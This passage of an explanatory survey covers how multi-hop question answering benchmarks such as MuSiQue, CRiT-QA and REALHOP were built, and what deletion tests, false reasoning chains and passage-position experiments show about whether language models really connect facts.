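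Next, a program looked for pairs of questions that could form a chain. The answer to the first question had to be a named entity that appears in the second, the answer to the second could not appear in the first, and the two questions had to be answered from different paragraphs. Because a shared name could still refer to two different things, the program also required that an entity tagger give both mentions the same type, that a Wikipedia search return the same first result for both, and that an entity-linking model match both to the same article. People who later reviewed the pairs rejected only 8%.

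### Disconnection filtering

Most of the candidate pairs failed the next stage, which checked whether they met the MuSiQue condition. Trivedi and colleagues trained two copies of Longformer on part of the data and tested them on held-out questions, rotating the parts so that the tests covered every question.

The models answered the first question in each pair without seeing any passages. A question was kept if their answers had an average F1 overlap of less than 0.5 with the correct answer, and 74.5% of the questions met this condition.

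The models saw the second question with the name masked, along with its own paragraph and nine distractors. The question was kept if their average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if they did not both pick out exactly the right paragraph. Only 26.5% of the questions passed, so for nearly three-quarters of the candidate second steps, a model could find the answer, or come close, without the crucial name. Nobody had written these questions to serve as second steps, so this suggests how rarely a connection is necessary when no one designs for it.

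The filter is looser than the condition in two ways. Trivedi and colleagues set the thresholds by reading sample predictions, and stricter thresholds would have left a smaller dataset. They also applied the no-passages test only to the first question of each pair, partly for simplicity and partly because the masked test already removes some of the second questions. "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" could therefore enter the dataset even if a model already knew the answer. The model could then find Nujoma in the text and recall his successor. This gap matters more now than in 2021, because newer models can answer more of the questions from memory.

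### From pairs to whole questions

The surviving pairs are links, and a program joined them into longer questions of six shapes.

| Hops | Shape | What the question asks for | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chain | The successor of Namibia's first president | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| 3 | Chain | The currency of the place where Billy Giles died | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
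| 3 | Two steps feed the third | The year the company behind "McDonaldization" opened in Horndean's country | McDonald's and England → 1974 |
| 4 | Chain | The year Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of a certain queen died, the queen being the one who brought Louis XVI style to the court | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| 4 | Two steps feed the third, which feeds the fourth | The number of Germans in a former colony, identified by Aruba's continent and Prazeres's country | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
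| 4 | A chain of two and a separate step feed the last | The year the captors of Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and the French → 1625 |

A drawback of the method is that hardly anyone would ask the longer questions. To keep the set varied, the program used each bridge entity in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100.

Reusing steps can also let a model memorize a last step that appears in both training and test questions. Trivedi and colleagues therefore split the data so that no training question shares a sub-question, a supporting paragraph or the answer to any step with a validation or test question.

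Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors found by keyword search. The search text was the sub-questions with the intermediate answers removed, and the search covered only paragraphs that support other single-hop questions in the pool. HotpotQA's distractors came from Wikipedia at large, and a model could learn to tell them from gold paragraphs without seeing the question, presumably because paragraphs that people chose to write questions about differ from ordinary ones. A model given only the passages identified HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6. On MuSiQue it scored 0.0, but it would have scored 66.4 if the distractors had come from all of Wikipedia.

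To see how much each precaution mattered, Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without it and trained three models on each version. The first read all the passages, the second could use only one paragraph, and the third never saw the question.

| Version of the dataset | All passages | One paragraph | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue as released | 42.3 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 50.3 | 41.7 | 12.4 |
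| No disconnection filter | 60.6 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Random split into training and test | 87.3 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

The scores are answer F1 on the validation set. Without the disconnection filter, the model limited to one paragraph did about as well as the one that read everything. A program had to word the questions in that version, so the comparison is slightly rough. The random split weakened the test most. With that split, a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, so it must have been recognising paragraphs and answers from training. The split mattered far more here than the distractors, although benchmark makers worry more about bad distractors.

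Trivedi and colleagues tried out 100 workers and kept 17 to write the final questions. A worker saw the sub-questions with their paragraphs, confirmed that the linked names referred to the same thing, and wrote one question that used every step. This produced 24,814 questions for about $11,000. Of these, 16,899 are two-hop, 5,910 are three-hop and 2,005 are four-hop, so results for the whole set mostly reflect two-hop performance.

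### Unanswerable twins

The stricter version of MuSiQue, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an unanswerable copy. The wording is identical, but the program picks one of the sub-questions at random and ensures that its answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. It can remove every passage that mentions that answer because the answer to every step is known. The 2020 sufficiency test for HotpotQA removed only the paragraphs that annotators had marked, so another passage could repeat the missing fact.

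As in the 2020 test, a model that mislabels either version scores zero on the pair. Under this rule, the best model's answer score on the test set fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The model limited to one paragraph fell from 35.7 to 2.3 because it had almost no way to tell that the evidence for another step was missing. One of the researchers judged 50 contexts by hand and agreed with the label in 45, so some labels may be wrong. The word-overlap clue that Chen and colleagues found in sufficiency tests made from HotpotQA might also occur here.

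### How good was the result?

Trivedi and colleagues had three crowd workers answer each of 125 MuSiQue questions and took the most common answer. These answers had an F1 of 78.0 against the reference, 28 points above the 49.8 that the best model of the time reached on the validation set. On the older 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same workers scored 83.2 and the best model 79.8, a gap of 3 points.

The winning model broke each question into sub-questions and answered them one by one. Its F1 was 57.9 on two hops, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four. If F1 is treated as a success rate, this is close to the 58, 44 and 33 that the opening calculation gives for p = 0.76. Another model, which read all the passages and answered in one go, scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. We would expect a constant score from a model that jumps to the last step, but the score doesn't prove that this model did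 so.

The one-paragraph model scored 32.0 on MuSiQue, about half of what it scored on HotpotQA (64.8) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (60.1), so simple shortcuts had clearly become less useful. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that a strong model could reach 37.8 on MuSiQue through disconnected reasoning, against 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But when the same kind of model could use any form of reasoning, it scored only 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so disconnected reasoning could account for about 80% of the score on both. MuSiQue was much harder, but by this measure the share of the score that required connecting all the facts hadn't grown. The comparison is slightly unfair to MuSiQue, because on a four-hop question a model may connect three facts properly and still count as disconnected.

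The filter didn't catch everything. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated it on the finished validation set, with models trained on MuSiQue itself, 79.0% of the second steps passed. That is three times the original rate, but about a fifth still failed.

Models now seem to do at least as well on MuSiQue as the crowd workers did. Tao and colleagues found that three models from 2026 answered 87.4% of 790 questions correctly on average, though this is a different measure from F1. Some of the remaining errors are due to defective questions. They found seven in a sample of 80, but they checked only those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, so the true rate may be higher. One of the seven asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and all nine models reasonably answered Mahmoud Mirza. Another asks which mountain can be seen from Portland, where several are visible.

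### Adding false chains

MuSiQue's distractors come from search results, which rarely contain a complete chain that competes with the right one, but researchers can write one themselves. Jiang and Bansal added fake paragraphs to HotpotQA in 2019, but each contained a wrong answer that no other passage led to. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced each question's chain from the entity it mentions to the answer, so they could target any hop with a distracting sentence.

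Bhuiya and colleagues went further and wrote false chains, each with its own bridge entity. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The true chain leads to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. The method changes one detail in the question's two steps, here "home" to "playoff". GPT-4 then writes two Wikipedia-style paragraphs to fit the altered steps. One describes the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. The false paragraphs fit together as well as the real ones, and only the word "home" in the question rules them out. They replace existing distractors, so the context doesn't get longer.

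GPT-3.5 scored 77.2 F1 on the original questions and 52.7 with false chains. Three open models lost between 12 and 20 points. GPT-4 lost 7 points with one false chain and 14 with two, even though it had written the paragraphs itself. Jiang and Bansal's paragraphs did not mislead these kinds of model.

To check whether the chain itself caused the models to lose points, Bhuiya and colleagues also tested them with fake paragraphs taken from different chains, which did not lead to one another. The three open models lost more points with linked paragraphs than with unlinked ones. The difference was large for Llama-2-13B, which lost 15 points with linked paragraphs and 7 with unlinked ones. GPT-3.5 lost slightly less with linked paragraphs (24 points) than with unlinked ones (25). So at least some of the models were following the false chain from one paragraph to the next. They were still combining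 information across paragraphs, but along a chain that answers a slightly different question.

That makes the result harder to interpret than a shortcut. A model that reports 4,500 seats may have combined two passages correctly but overlooked one word. Bhuiya and colleagues rightly see this attention to detail as part of reading well, but it's a different ability from combining facts, and we can't tell from the drop in score which one failed.

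People also found these questions harder than the paper suggests. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded from a user study that the false paragraphs are no problem for humans. The five participants, all with at least a college education, answered 49 questions. They saw only the relevant lines, chose from four or five options, and averaged 70.6%. Combining their answers, mostly by majority vote, gave a score of 84.6%. The scores are lower partly because an answer was marked wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction between the sources. But the participants' test was much easier than the models', so a 70.6% average is weak evidence that the false paragraphs don't affect people.

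FalseCoTQA, which Serbanescu, Alavi and colleagues published in 2025, also adds complete false chains, and one part of it uses MuSiQue questions. Its false steps draw on background knowledge, while Bhuiya's come from changing a detail of the question. In Tao's tests, even the three models from 2026 averaged only 63.8% on 300 of these questions, over 20 points below their score on ordinary MuSiQue.

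### Replacing the facts

False chains don't prevent a model from remembering the right answer. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) addresses both memory and shortcuts by using a language model to rewrite MuSiQue in two stages.

In the first stage, it writes out the chain behind each question as a series of facts and replaces the answer to every step with an invented one. The wording of the question stays the same. For the question about Namibia, the first president might become Oren Valdis and the successor Mira Tolland. The language model then rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match, adjusting the surrounding sentences so that the text still reads smoothly. The correct answer is now Mira Tolland, which no model could have learned in training.

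In the second stage, it adds a false chain for each hop, which goes wrong at that hop. In the Namibia example, a false chain could start from the country's first prime minister and give that person a successor too. Each false answer has the same type as the true one, such as a person or a date, so a model can't find the answer by looking for the only name. A model has to check every step to avoid all the false chains. Bhuiya's method, by contrast, starts from questions with two steps.

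Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each stage separately. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| What the model reads | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original supporting passages | 34.96 | 47.36 |
| The passages with invented entities | 24.77 | 31.18 |
| Invented entities and false chains | 19.30 | 25.20 |
| No passages | 0.00 | 1.27 |

The zero in the last row confirms that the answers cannot come from memory. The invented entities account for about two-thirds of the total drop in exact match, and the false chains account for the rest. Larger models also scored lower on CRiT-QA than on MuSiQue, with GPT-4o falling from 47.66 to 39.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 54.86 to 40.25. These figures may not hold for current models, which are well ahead of both.

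Scores also fall as the number of hops rises. GPT-4o scored 43.84 on two-hop questions, 36.71 on three-hop questions and 31.85 on four-hop questions. But questions with more hops also come with more false chains, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to the extra steps rather than the extra distractors.

### What the invented facts cost

Invented facts keep a model from skipping a step by using what it already knows. However carefully the distractors are chosen, a model may still know who succeeded Sam Nujoma without reading the documents. The invented facts are generated automatically, so anyone can produce new names if the old ones leak into training data.

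But the 10 points that Qwen lost in the first stage have several possible explanations. The model may have been recalling some of the original answers, in which case the lower score is more accurate. It may also have read the invented text correctly but answered from memory. CRiT-QA keeps the real names in the question, so the passages contradict what the model learned about Namibia in training. Yun and colleagues did tell the models to use only the passages, so a model that ignores them is reading badly, but this would not show that it can't combine two facts. Tao and colleagues avoid some of this conflict in their own benchmark by inventing the names in the question as well.

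A third possibility is that the rewriting made the text worse. People checked Bhuiya's paragraphs, and of the 132 examples made by changing an ordinary word rather than a name, 13 contradicted the real evidence. Yun and colleagues describe a fully automatic process with no such check. If a false chain fits the question, the model loses points for a reasonable answer. Yun and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model's writing may have stylistic quirks that reveal the right passages, which would make the test too easy. They didn't test a model on the passages without the question, which is how Trivedi and colleagues discovered that HotpotQA's distractors can be recognized.

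Asking the sub-questions separately would largely show where a model goes wrong. If it answers each step from the invented passages but fails the whole question, it is failing to combine the steps. If it fails the steps too, the problem lies in the text or in how readily the model accepts it. Bhuiya and colleagues ran this test with Llama-2-13B on ordinary HotpotQA questions, and in 25% of cases it got both steps right and the whole question wrong. MuSiQue supplies the steps for every question, so the same test would be easy to run on CRiT-QA.

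Without a test like that, a lower score shows only that the benchmark is harder. Ambiguous questions, contradictory passages and strange names all make a benchmark harder without making it a better test of integration. Tao and colleagues ran the same three models on two benchmarks, and the models scored 87.8% on Bhuiya's questions and 63.8% on FalseCoTQA. But when the researchers deleted the evidence for one hop, the models lost slightly more of their correct answers on Bhuiya's questions. The samples differ, so the small difference in losses means little, but FalseCoTQA's greater difficulty evidently didn't make its answers depend more on each hop.

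## Do the right answers of current models depend on every step?

A more direct test than accuracy is to delete the evidence for one hop and see whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the model didn't need that evidence. Tao and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University ran this test in September 2026 on five benchmarks with three models from that year: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They then rebuilt some of the questions so that models would need the deleted evidence, and called the method and the new benchmarks REALHOP.

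The 2020 probe for disconnected reasoning also removed supporting facts, but it needed the model's confidence in each answer, whereas Tao's test needs only the answers.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The model first answers a question with all the passages. If the answer is right, the researchers delete the evidence for one hop and ask again. They then restore that evidence, delete the next hop's, and continue until they have tested every hop. The *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR) is the average share of hops whose deletion makes the model fail, among the questions it got right:

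BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) × Σ_{i in I⁺} [ (1 / |Hᵢ|) × Σ_{h in Hᵢ} (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

I⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full context, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it fails.

Suppose a model gets three two-hop questions right. It fails the first after either deletion, the second after only one, and the third after neither. The shares of deletions that make it fail are 1, 0.5 and 0, so BNR, their average, is 50%. Each question contributes one share, so a four-hop question counts the same as a two-hop question.

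The same 50% could also come from a model that always skips to the last step. If it has no knowledge beyond the text, it fails only when the passage with the answer is missing, which is half of the deletions on two-hop questions, a third on three-hop questions and a quarter on four-hop questions. Tao's 790 MuSiQue questions consist of 430 with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four, so such a model would have a BNR of about 41%.

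A model might also fail after a deletion because the context is shorter, or because models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second run. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a control that deletes background text of about the same length as the evidence. On MuSiQue, the two lengths had to match within five tokens (the word fragments that models process) or 5%, whichever was larger. Between 96.6% and 97.8% of right answers stayed right under this control, compared with only 73.4% to 76.3% when a supporting paragraph was deleted. BNR doesn't subtract the two or three percent that fail anyway, and most of the published figures come from a single run per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

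### What the three models needed

The audit covered the 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of the other benchmarks. The FalseCoTQA questions came from the MuSiQue part of that benchmark. The plausible distractors are the false chains that Bhuiya and colleagues added to HotpotQA. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three models.

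| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The three models differed little. On MuSiQue, for example, BNR ran from 25.2% for Gemini to 28.9% for DeepSeek.

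MuSiQue's 27.4% is well below the 41% of a model that always jumps to the last step. So the models must often have answered correctly without the passage that was supposed to contain the answer. Even if every failure had come from deleting that passage, they would still have answered at least a quarter of the questions correctly without it. Skipping hops can't explain this by itself, so some answers must have come from memory, another passage or a guess.

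HotpotQA's 16.6% is lower still, but the deletions there were smaller. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the supporting sentences of one article, while on MuSiQue they removed the whole paragraph. The remaining sentences may sometimes have been enough to answer the question. A model can also guess the answers to many comparison questions when one side of the comparison is missing. Models probably answered some questions from memory too, since HotpotQA was the benchmark that GPT-4o answered most often without any passages in Fang and colleagues' tests.

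False chains raised BNR considerably, to 43.5% and 48.9%. But a model would get about 48.9% on two-hop questions if it needed only the passage with the answer, or if it needed both passages for half of the questions and neither for the other half. The average can't distinguish these cases, and Tao and colleagues don't report BNR for each position in the chain.

### Rebuilding the questions

REALHOP changes each question in three ways to raise BNR. Tao and colleagues illustrate the changes with a question about where a manuscript by a man's son is on display.

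The method first replaces the original names. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, and the museum becomes the Harbor Museum. The new names appear in the question and in newly written evidence, so the model can't recall the answer. The original passages stay in the context with the real names unchanged, and the method adds the new sentences to the passages that contained the original evidence.

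Next, the method splits at least half of the relations in each chain, always including the last, into premises that establish the relation only when combined. For example, instead of a sentence placing *Winter Letters* in the Harbor Museum, one sentence lists the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another names the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The number of hops stays the same because both premises belong to one step. However, the deletions on MuSiQue remove the whole paragraph, so they don't test whether a model needs both premises.

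The last change adds complete paths to wrong answers. For example, Evan Hale's son Liam wrote *Winter Letters*, but Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A reader who mistakes the nephew for the son can follow the nephew's path to the end and reach the wrong museum. At least one such path departs from the question at each hop. These paths resemble the false chains in CRiT-QA.

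Programs and language models checked the results for missing facts, ambiguous references and paths that accidentally led to a second right answer. Tao and colleagues finished these checks before testing any model, so they didn't pick questions for their high BNR. Two people then read 100 of the finished MuSiQue questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, a pronoun in the evidence referred to the wrong person.

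On the same 790 MuSiQue questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4% in the rebuilt version, and no model was below 93.9%. Accuracy with the full context fell from 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%. BNR counts only questions that the model got right, so the gain might have come from a change in which questions those were. Tao and colleagues therefore recomputed BNR on the questions that each model got right in both versions, between 482 and 599 per model, and the gain was still 66.6 to 69.7 points.

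More right answers failed in the control than before. Between 89.7% and 93.0% stayed right when background text was deleted, so 7% to 10% failed with all the evidence still there. Instability therefore probably explains some of the 94.4% of right answers that failed when a supporting paragraph was deleted. It can't explain a large part, since only about 6% stayed right after that deletion.

On the full context, between 64.3% and 69.5% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path, which is the kind of error the test was designed to produce. The models had usually found a chain of the right shape but accepted a relation that didn't fit the question. These errors are ambiguous in the same way as Bhuiya's false chains, because a model that confuses a son with a nephew may still be combining passages competently.

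Tao and colleagues also rebuilt questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that links to the Wikipedia articles behind each question but doesn't mark the hops. A language model inferred each chain and quoted the evidence for each step. On the original questions, the three models had an accuracy of 97.5% to 98.8% and a BNR of only 6.6% to 8.1%. On the rebuilt questions, accuracy was 68.4% to 86.0% and BNR was 88.9% to 89.9%. There were only 81 selected question pairs, and BNR on the originals may be so low partly because the contexts contain long stretches of the articles, which can still state a fact in other words after the quoted sentence is removed.

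### Which change did the work

Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on 73 MuSiQue questions, after removing seven defective ones from a sample of 80. They used two kinds of competing path. A *strict* path must differ from the question only at the hop it targets. For the step about who wrote the manuscript, the path might be that Liam Hale translated another manuscript, which a named museum displays. A *flexible* path may also differ at later hops, for example with a manuscript that a museum stores but doesn't display.

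The table gives average accuracy for six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and accuracy and BNR for the three from 2026.

| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, 2026 models | BNR, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Rewritten evidence and flexible paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten evidence and strict paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
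| Rewritten evidence and both kinds of path | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the true path with new names and split relations more than doubled BNR but lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by only two points. Adding competing paths of either kind then raised BNR by roughly 30 points, and adding both kinds raised it by a few more.

With rewritten evidence alone, the models cannot recall the answer, and the BNR is 57.9%. A model that always jumped to the last step would have a BNR of about 41% on this sample, because it would fail whenever the passage with the invented answer was deleted. That leaves only 17 points for all the earlier hops. Assuming that deleting the last hop always made the models fail, they still got the right answer roughly 70% of the time when the evidence for an earlier hop was missing. With both kinds of competing path, the same calculation gives about 15%.

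The new names stopped the models from recalling the answer, but the earlier steps mattered only once the competing paths were added. This is probably because, without the sentence about Evan Hale's son, the passages still mention one invented manuscript in one invented museum, and a model can simply name the museum. Once *Cedar Pages* and the West Museum are also there, it has to choose between museums. The rewritten version without competing paths may even be easier to answer by a shortcut than ordinary MuSiQue, because invented names stand out among passages about real people. The 70% therefore doesn't carry over to the original questions.

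The older models scored 46 points lower on the full version than on the original questions, compared with 12 points for the 2026 models. Tao and colleagues didn't compute BNR for the older models, which got too few of the hardest questions right, so it isn't clear how much these models relied on shortcuts.

Other studies disagree about whether invented names by themselves make reading harder. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 questions about Wikipedia introductions and produced ten versions of each with fictitious people, places and numbers. All nine models they tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, and the drops reached 15.7%. When the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so memory usually wasn't overriding the text. In *SynthWorlds* (2025), which also pairs real and renamed versions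 of its questions, models that had the relevant text did equally well or better with the new names. The two-point drop for Tao's 2026 models is closer to the *SynthWorlds* result and suggests that strange names explain little of REALHOP's difficulty for current models.

### The long-context version

The largest REALHOP test has 216 questions on documents from LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The prompts run from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Tao and colleagues invented a new chain for each question, kept only the style of the original, and scattered the true and competing facts across the document. Sixteen models, each at its highest reasoning setting, answered every question three times in their own words. The table shows accuracy for eight of the models, with the three-run average in the middle column.

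| Model | Original LongBench v2 | REALHOP, own words | REALHOP, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 82.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 52.6 | 79.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3 | 42.4 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 29.5 | 38.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 | 26.1 | 49.5 |

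The best and worst models were 13.9 points apart on the original questions, but scores on the new ones ranged from 26.1% to 82.6%. The order also changed, with Gemini 3.5 Flash falling from first place to twelfth. The range was still 59.2 points when models had four options to choose from, so free-form answers aren't the only reason it widened.

A wide range of scores shows that the test separates models, but not which ability separates them. These models also have to find each fact in a text that may be as long as several novels, and a model that misses one sentence fails in the same way as one that finds every fact but connects them badly.

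BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1%, so right answers almost always depended on every hop. But Tao and colleagues measured it only for the same three models as before, which got 27% to 41% of the questions right in the run they used, or about 60 to 90 questions per model. They didn't measure it for Claude Opus 5, which answered most of the questions and would have been the more interesting case.

They also deleted a random fifth of each document, in three separate trials. If an answer depended on one particular place in the text, each deletion would have a 20% chance of removing it, and the answer would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving all three. On a sample of 100 original LongBench v2 questions, between 75% and 82% of right answers survived all three. Many of those questions evidently have support in more than one place, or need less of the document than its length suggests. On the 216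 questions of the matched set, the deletions lowered the three models' scores by 1.4 to 2.3 points in the original version and by 11.4 to 23.8 points in the REALHOP version.

The sixteen models don't include the strongest current ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as a major step up from Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither announcement gives a REALHOP score, and there seems to be no published score for any later model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, so the table's top score of 82.6% is probably already out of date.

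### What a surviving answer means

A low BNR on the original benchmarks does not prove that the models take shortcuts. Like the 2020 probe, BNR also counts a hop as unnecessary when a model has memorized the deleted fact and combines it with the remaining text. If the passage on Namibia's first president is deleted, a model may still answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" because his is the only succession left in the text, or because it has memorized that Sam Nujoma was the first president and finds his successor in the text.

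Tao and colleagues say that BNR measures whether a right answer stays right after a deletion, and that it can't show whether the model used the hop internally. A deletion shows what a model can do without the evidence, which may differ from what it did when it had the evidence.

An experiment outside multi-hop question answering shows how large this gap can be. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 96 questions about biology papers, giving it the key passage for each. In half of the runs, they replaced the names of genes, drugs and the like with meaningless codes. With the complete passage, the model scored 99.0% whether it saw names or codes, so it didn't need what it knew about the names. When they blacked out everything else in the passage, it scored 53.1% with the names and 39.6% with the codes, so the names helped only once the evidence was gone.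 By the logic of BNR, the questions it still answered correctly didn't need the passage, although the model may well have been reading the passage when it was available.

In the same study, Claude Opus 5 was more accurate on a set of predictions about clinical trials when Brilli and Georgila removed the file of evidence (83.6% without it, 78.3% with it). Removing a block of text also changes the length and format of the prompt, and they conclude that a deletion alone can't establish that a model used the content. Tao's background control deals with the length, at least, and Tao's competing paths are a more direct test of whether a model uses the content, because it has to tell the true path from several similar ones to answer correctly.

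Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, came closer to separating recall from shortcuts. They removed the first-hop passage from MuSiQue questions. They also asked the model the first sub-question without any passages, to see whether it already knew the missing fact. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote out its reasoning before answering two-hop questions. Removing the passage lowered its accuracy from 40.2% to 30.0% when it knew the missing fact, and from 40.3% to 14.8% when it didn't.

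This gives some support to both explanations. Recall made up for much of the missing passage, but the model still kept over a third of its accuracy when it had neither the passage nor the knowledge, and those answers must have come from shortcuts or luck. Shortcuts seem to matter more on longer questions. With four hops and no knowledge of the first fact, accuracy was 24.3% both before and after the deletion. A model of this size and age has far less stored knowledge than the three that Tao and colleagues tested, so recall should account for more of the answers that stayed correct in their audit.

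Models also take shortcuts on questions they cannot answer from memory. *NeoQA* (2025) asks multi-hop questions about invented news events. When the bridge entity was removed, one older open model, Phi-3 medium, often kept its original answer. Another, Qwen2.5-14B, mostly declined to answer when the context had no distracting articles, but with distracting articles present, it answered as if the evidence were complete. Tao's results with rewritten evidence suggest that models from 2026 also take shortcuts.

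Models may produce some answers without combining information at all. When Fang and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, GPT-4o still gave the original answer to 18% of the new questions, and Claude 3 Haiku to 40%. That would be unexpected from a model that worked through the passages to answer the new question.

Tao and colleagues don't report a test like Huang's, although MuSiQue supplies the sub-questions it needs. Asking the three models for each deleted fact on its own would show how many of the answers that survived the deletions could rest on recall. It would probably overstate how many do, because models don't always use the facts they know. In *FondueQA*, Frey (2026) deleted documents from questions in which each fact appears in only one place. Models made up for the loss more often when the missing fact concerned a well-known person or thing. But they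 sometimes failed to use a fact they could recall when asked directly, particularly if the remaining text mentioned a plausible alternative. Such alternatives lowered exact match by up to 15 points.

This also affects how to interpret the higher BNR on FalseCoTQA and on Bhuiya's plausible distractors. Both keep real names, so a model may know the deleted fact, and both leave the false chain in place after the deletion. A model that would have filled the gap from memory may follow the false chain instead and fail. That would raise BNR even if the false chain didn't change how the model read the full context.

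## Why do models miss connections in long documents and across many sources?

A model can fail a multi-hop question by missing one of the facts, or by finding them all and failing to connect them. For example, suppose the question is who succeeded Namibia's first president. A model that misses the passage on Sam Nujoma can't identify whose successor to find. Another model may find both that passage and the one on his successor, but still answer "Sam Nujoma" because it stopped a step early. Both failures score zero, so REALHOP's long-context scores don't show which was more common.

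A model can miss a connection because it overlooks the relevant facts or because it can't combine them. Better search or a shorter context helps with the first problem but not the second. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model only the passages needed to answer the question, or tell it where those passages are, and see which errors remain.

### Moving the facts

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two gold passages among 16 distractors and varied only the positions of the gold passages. They divided the 18 passages into a first, middle and last block of six. In one test, both gold passages were in the same block, one to five places apart. In the other, they were in different blocks, 6 or 12 places apart. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, scored by exact match, and 402 multiple-choice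 questions from NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news events.

Within a block, the distance between the two passages typically changed accuracy by 3 points or less. The choice of block mattered more. On MuSiQue, accuracy differed by an average of 8.3 points between blocks and 1.9 points within a block, and the gap between blocks reached 14.75 points for Ministral-8B.

When the two passages were in different blocks, accuracy fell most of the way to the level of the worse block. The table shows exact-match scores on MuSiQue for two of the models.

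| Position of the two gold passages | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first block | 29.71 | 35.67 |
| Both in the middle block | 18.67 | 28.15 |
| One in each | 21.54 | 30.12 |

Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because the worst-placed fact limits the whole chain. Both models did slightly better than a strict version of this claim predicts, scoring about a quarter of the way up from the worse block to the better one. Much of the effect would occur even if a model noticed each fact independently, with a probability that depended only on the block. The score for a split pair would then be the geometric mean of the other two scores, which is 23.6 for Ministral and 31.7 for Qwen. The actual scores are only about two points lower.

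According to Zhang and colleagues, two earlier studies, one by George Baker and colleagues in 2024 and the masking study by Huang and colleagues, found that accuracy declines steadily as the facts move apart. The earlier and later findings may be compatible. Moving one fact away from another also changes its position in the text, so an effect of position can look like an effect of distance. Qwen2.5-14B's scores support this reading. It scored 27.66 with one gold passage in the middle block and one in the last, six places apart, compared with 28.15 when both were in the middle block and 27.61 when both were in the last. The extra distance made little difference.

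But these texts are short, since MuSiQue's paragraphs have at most 300 words and 18 of them come to no more than 5,400. The experiment can't show whether distance matters when a hundred thousand words separate two facts, and Baker's result may still hold at that distance.

### Pointing to the facts

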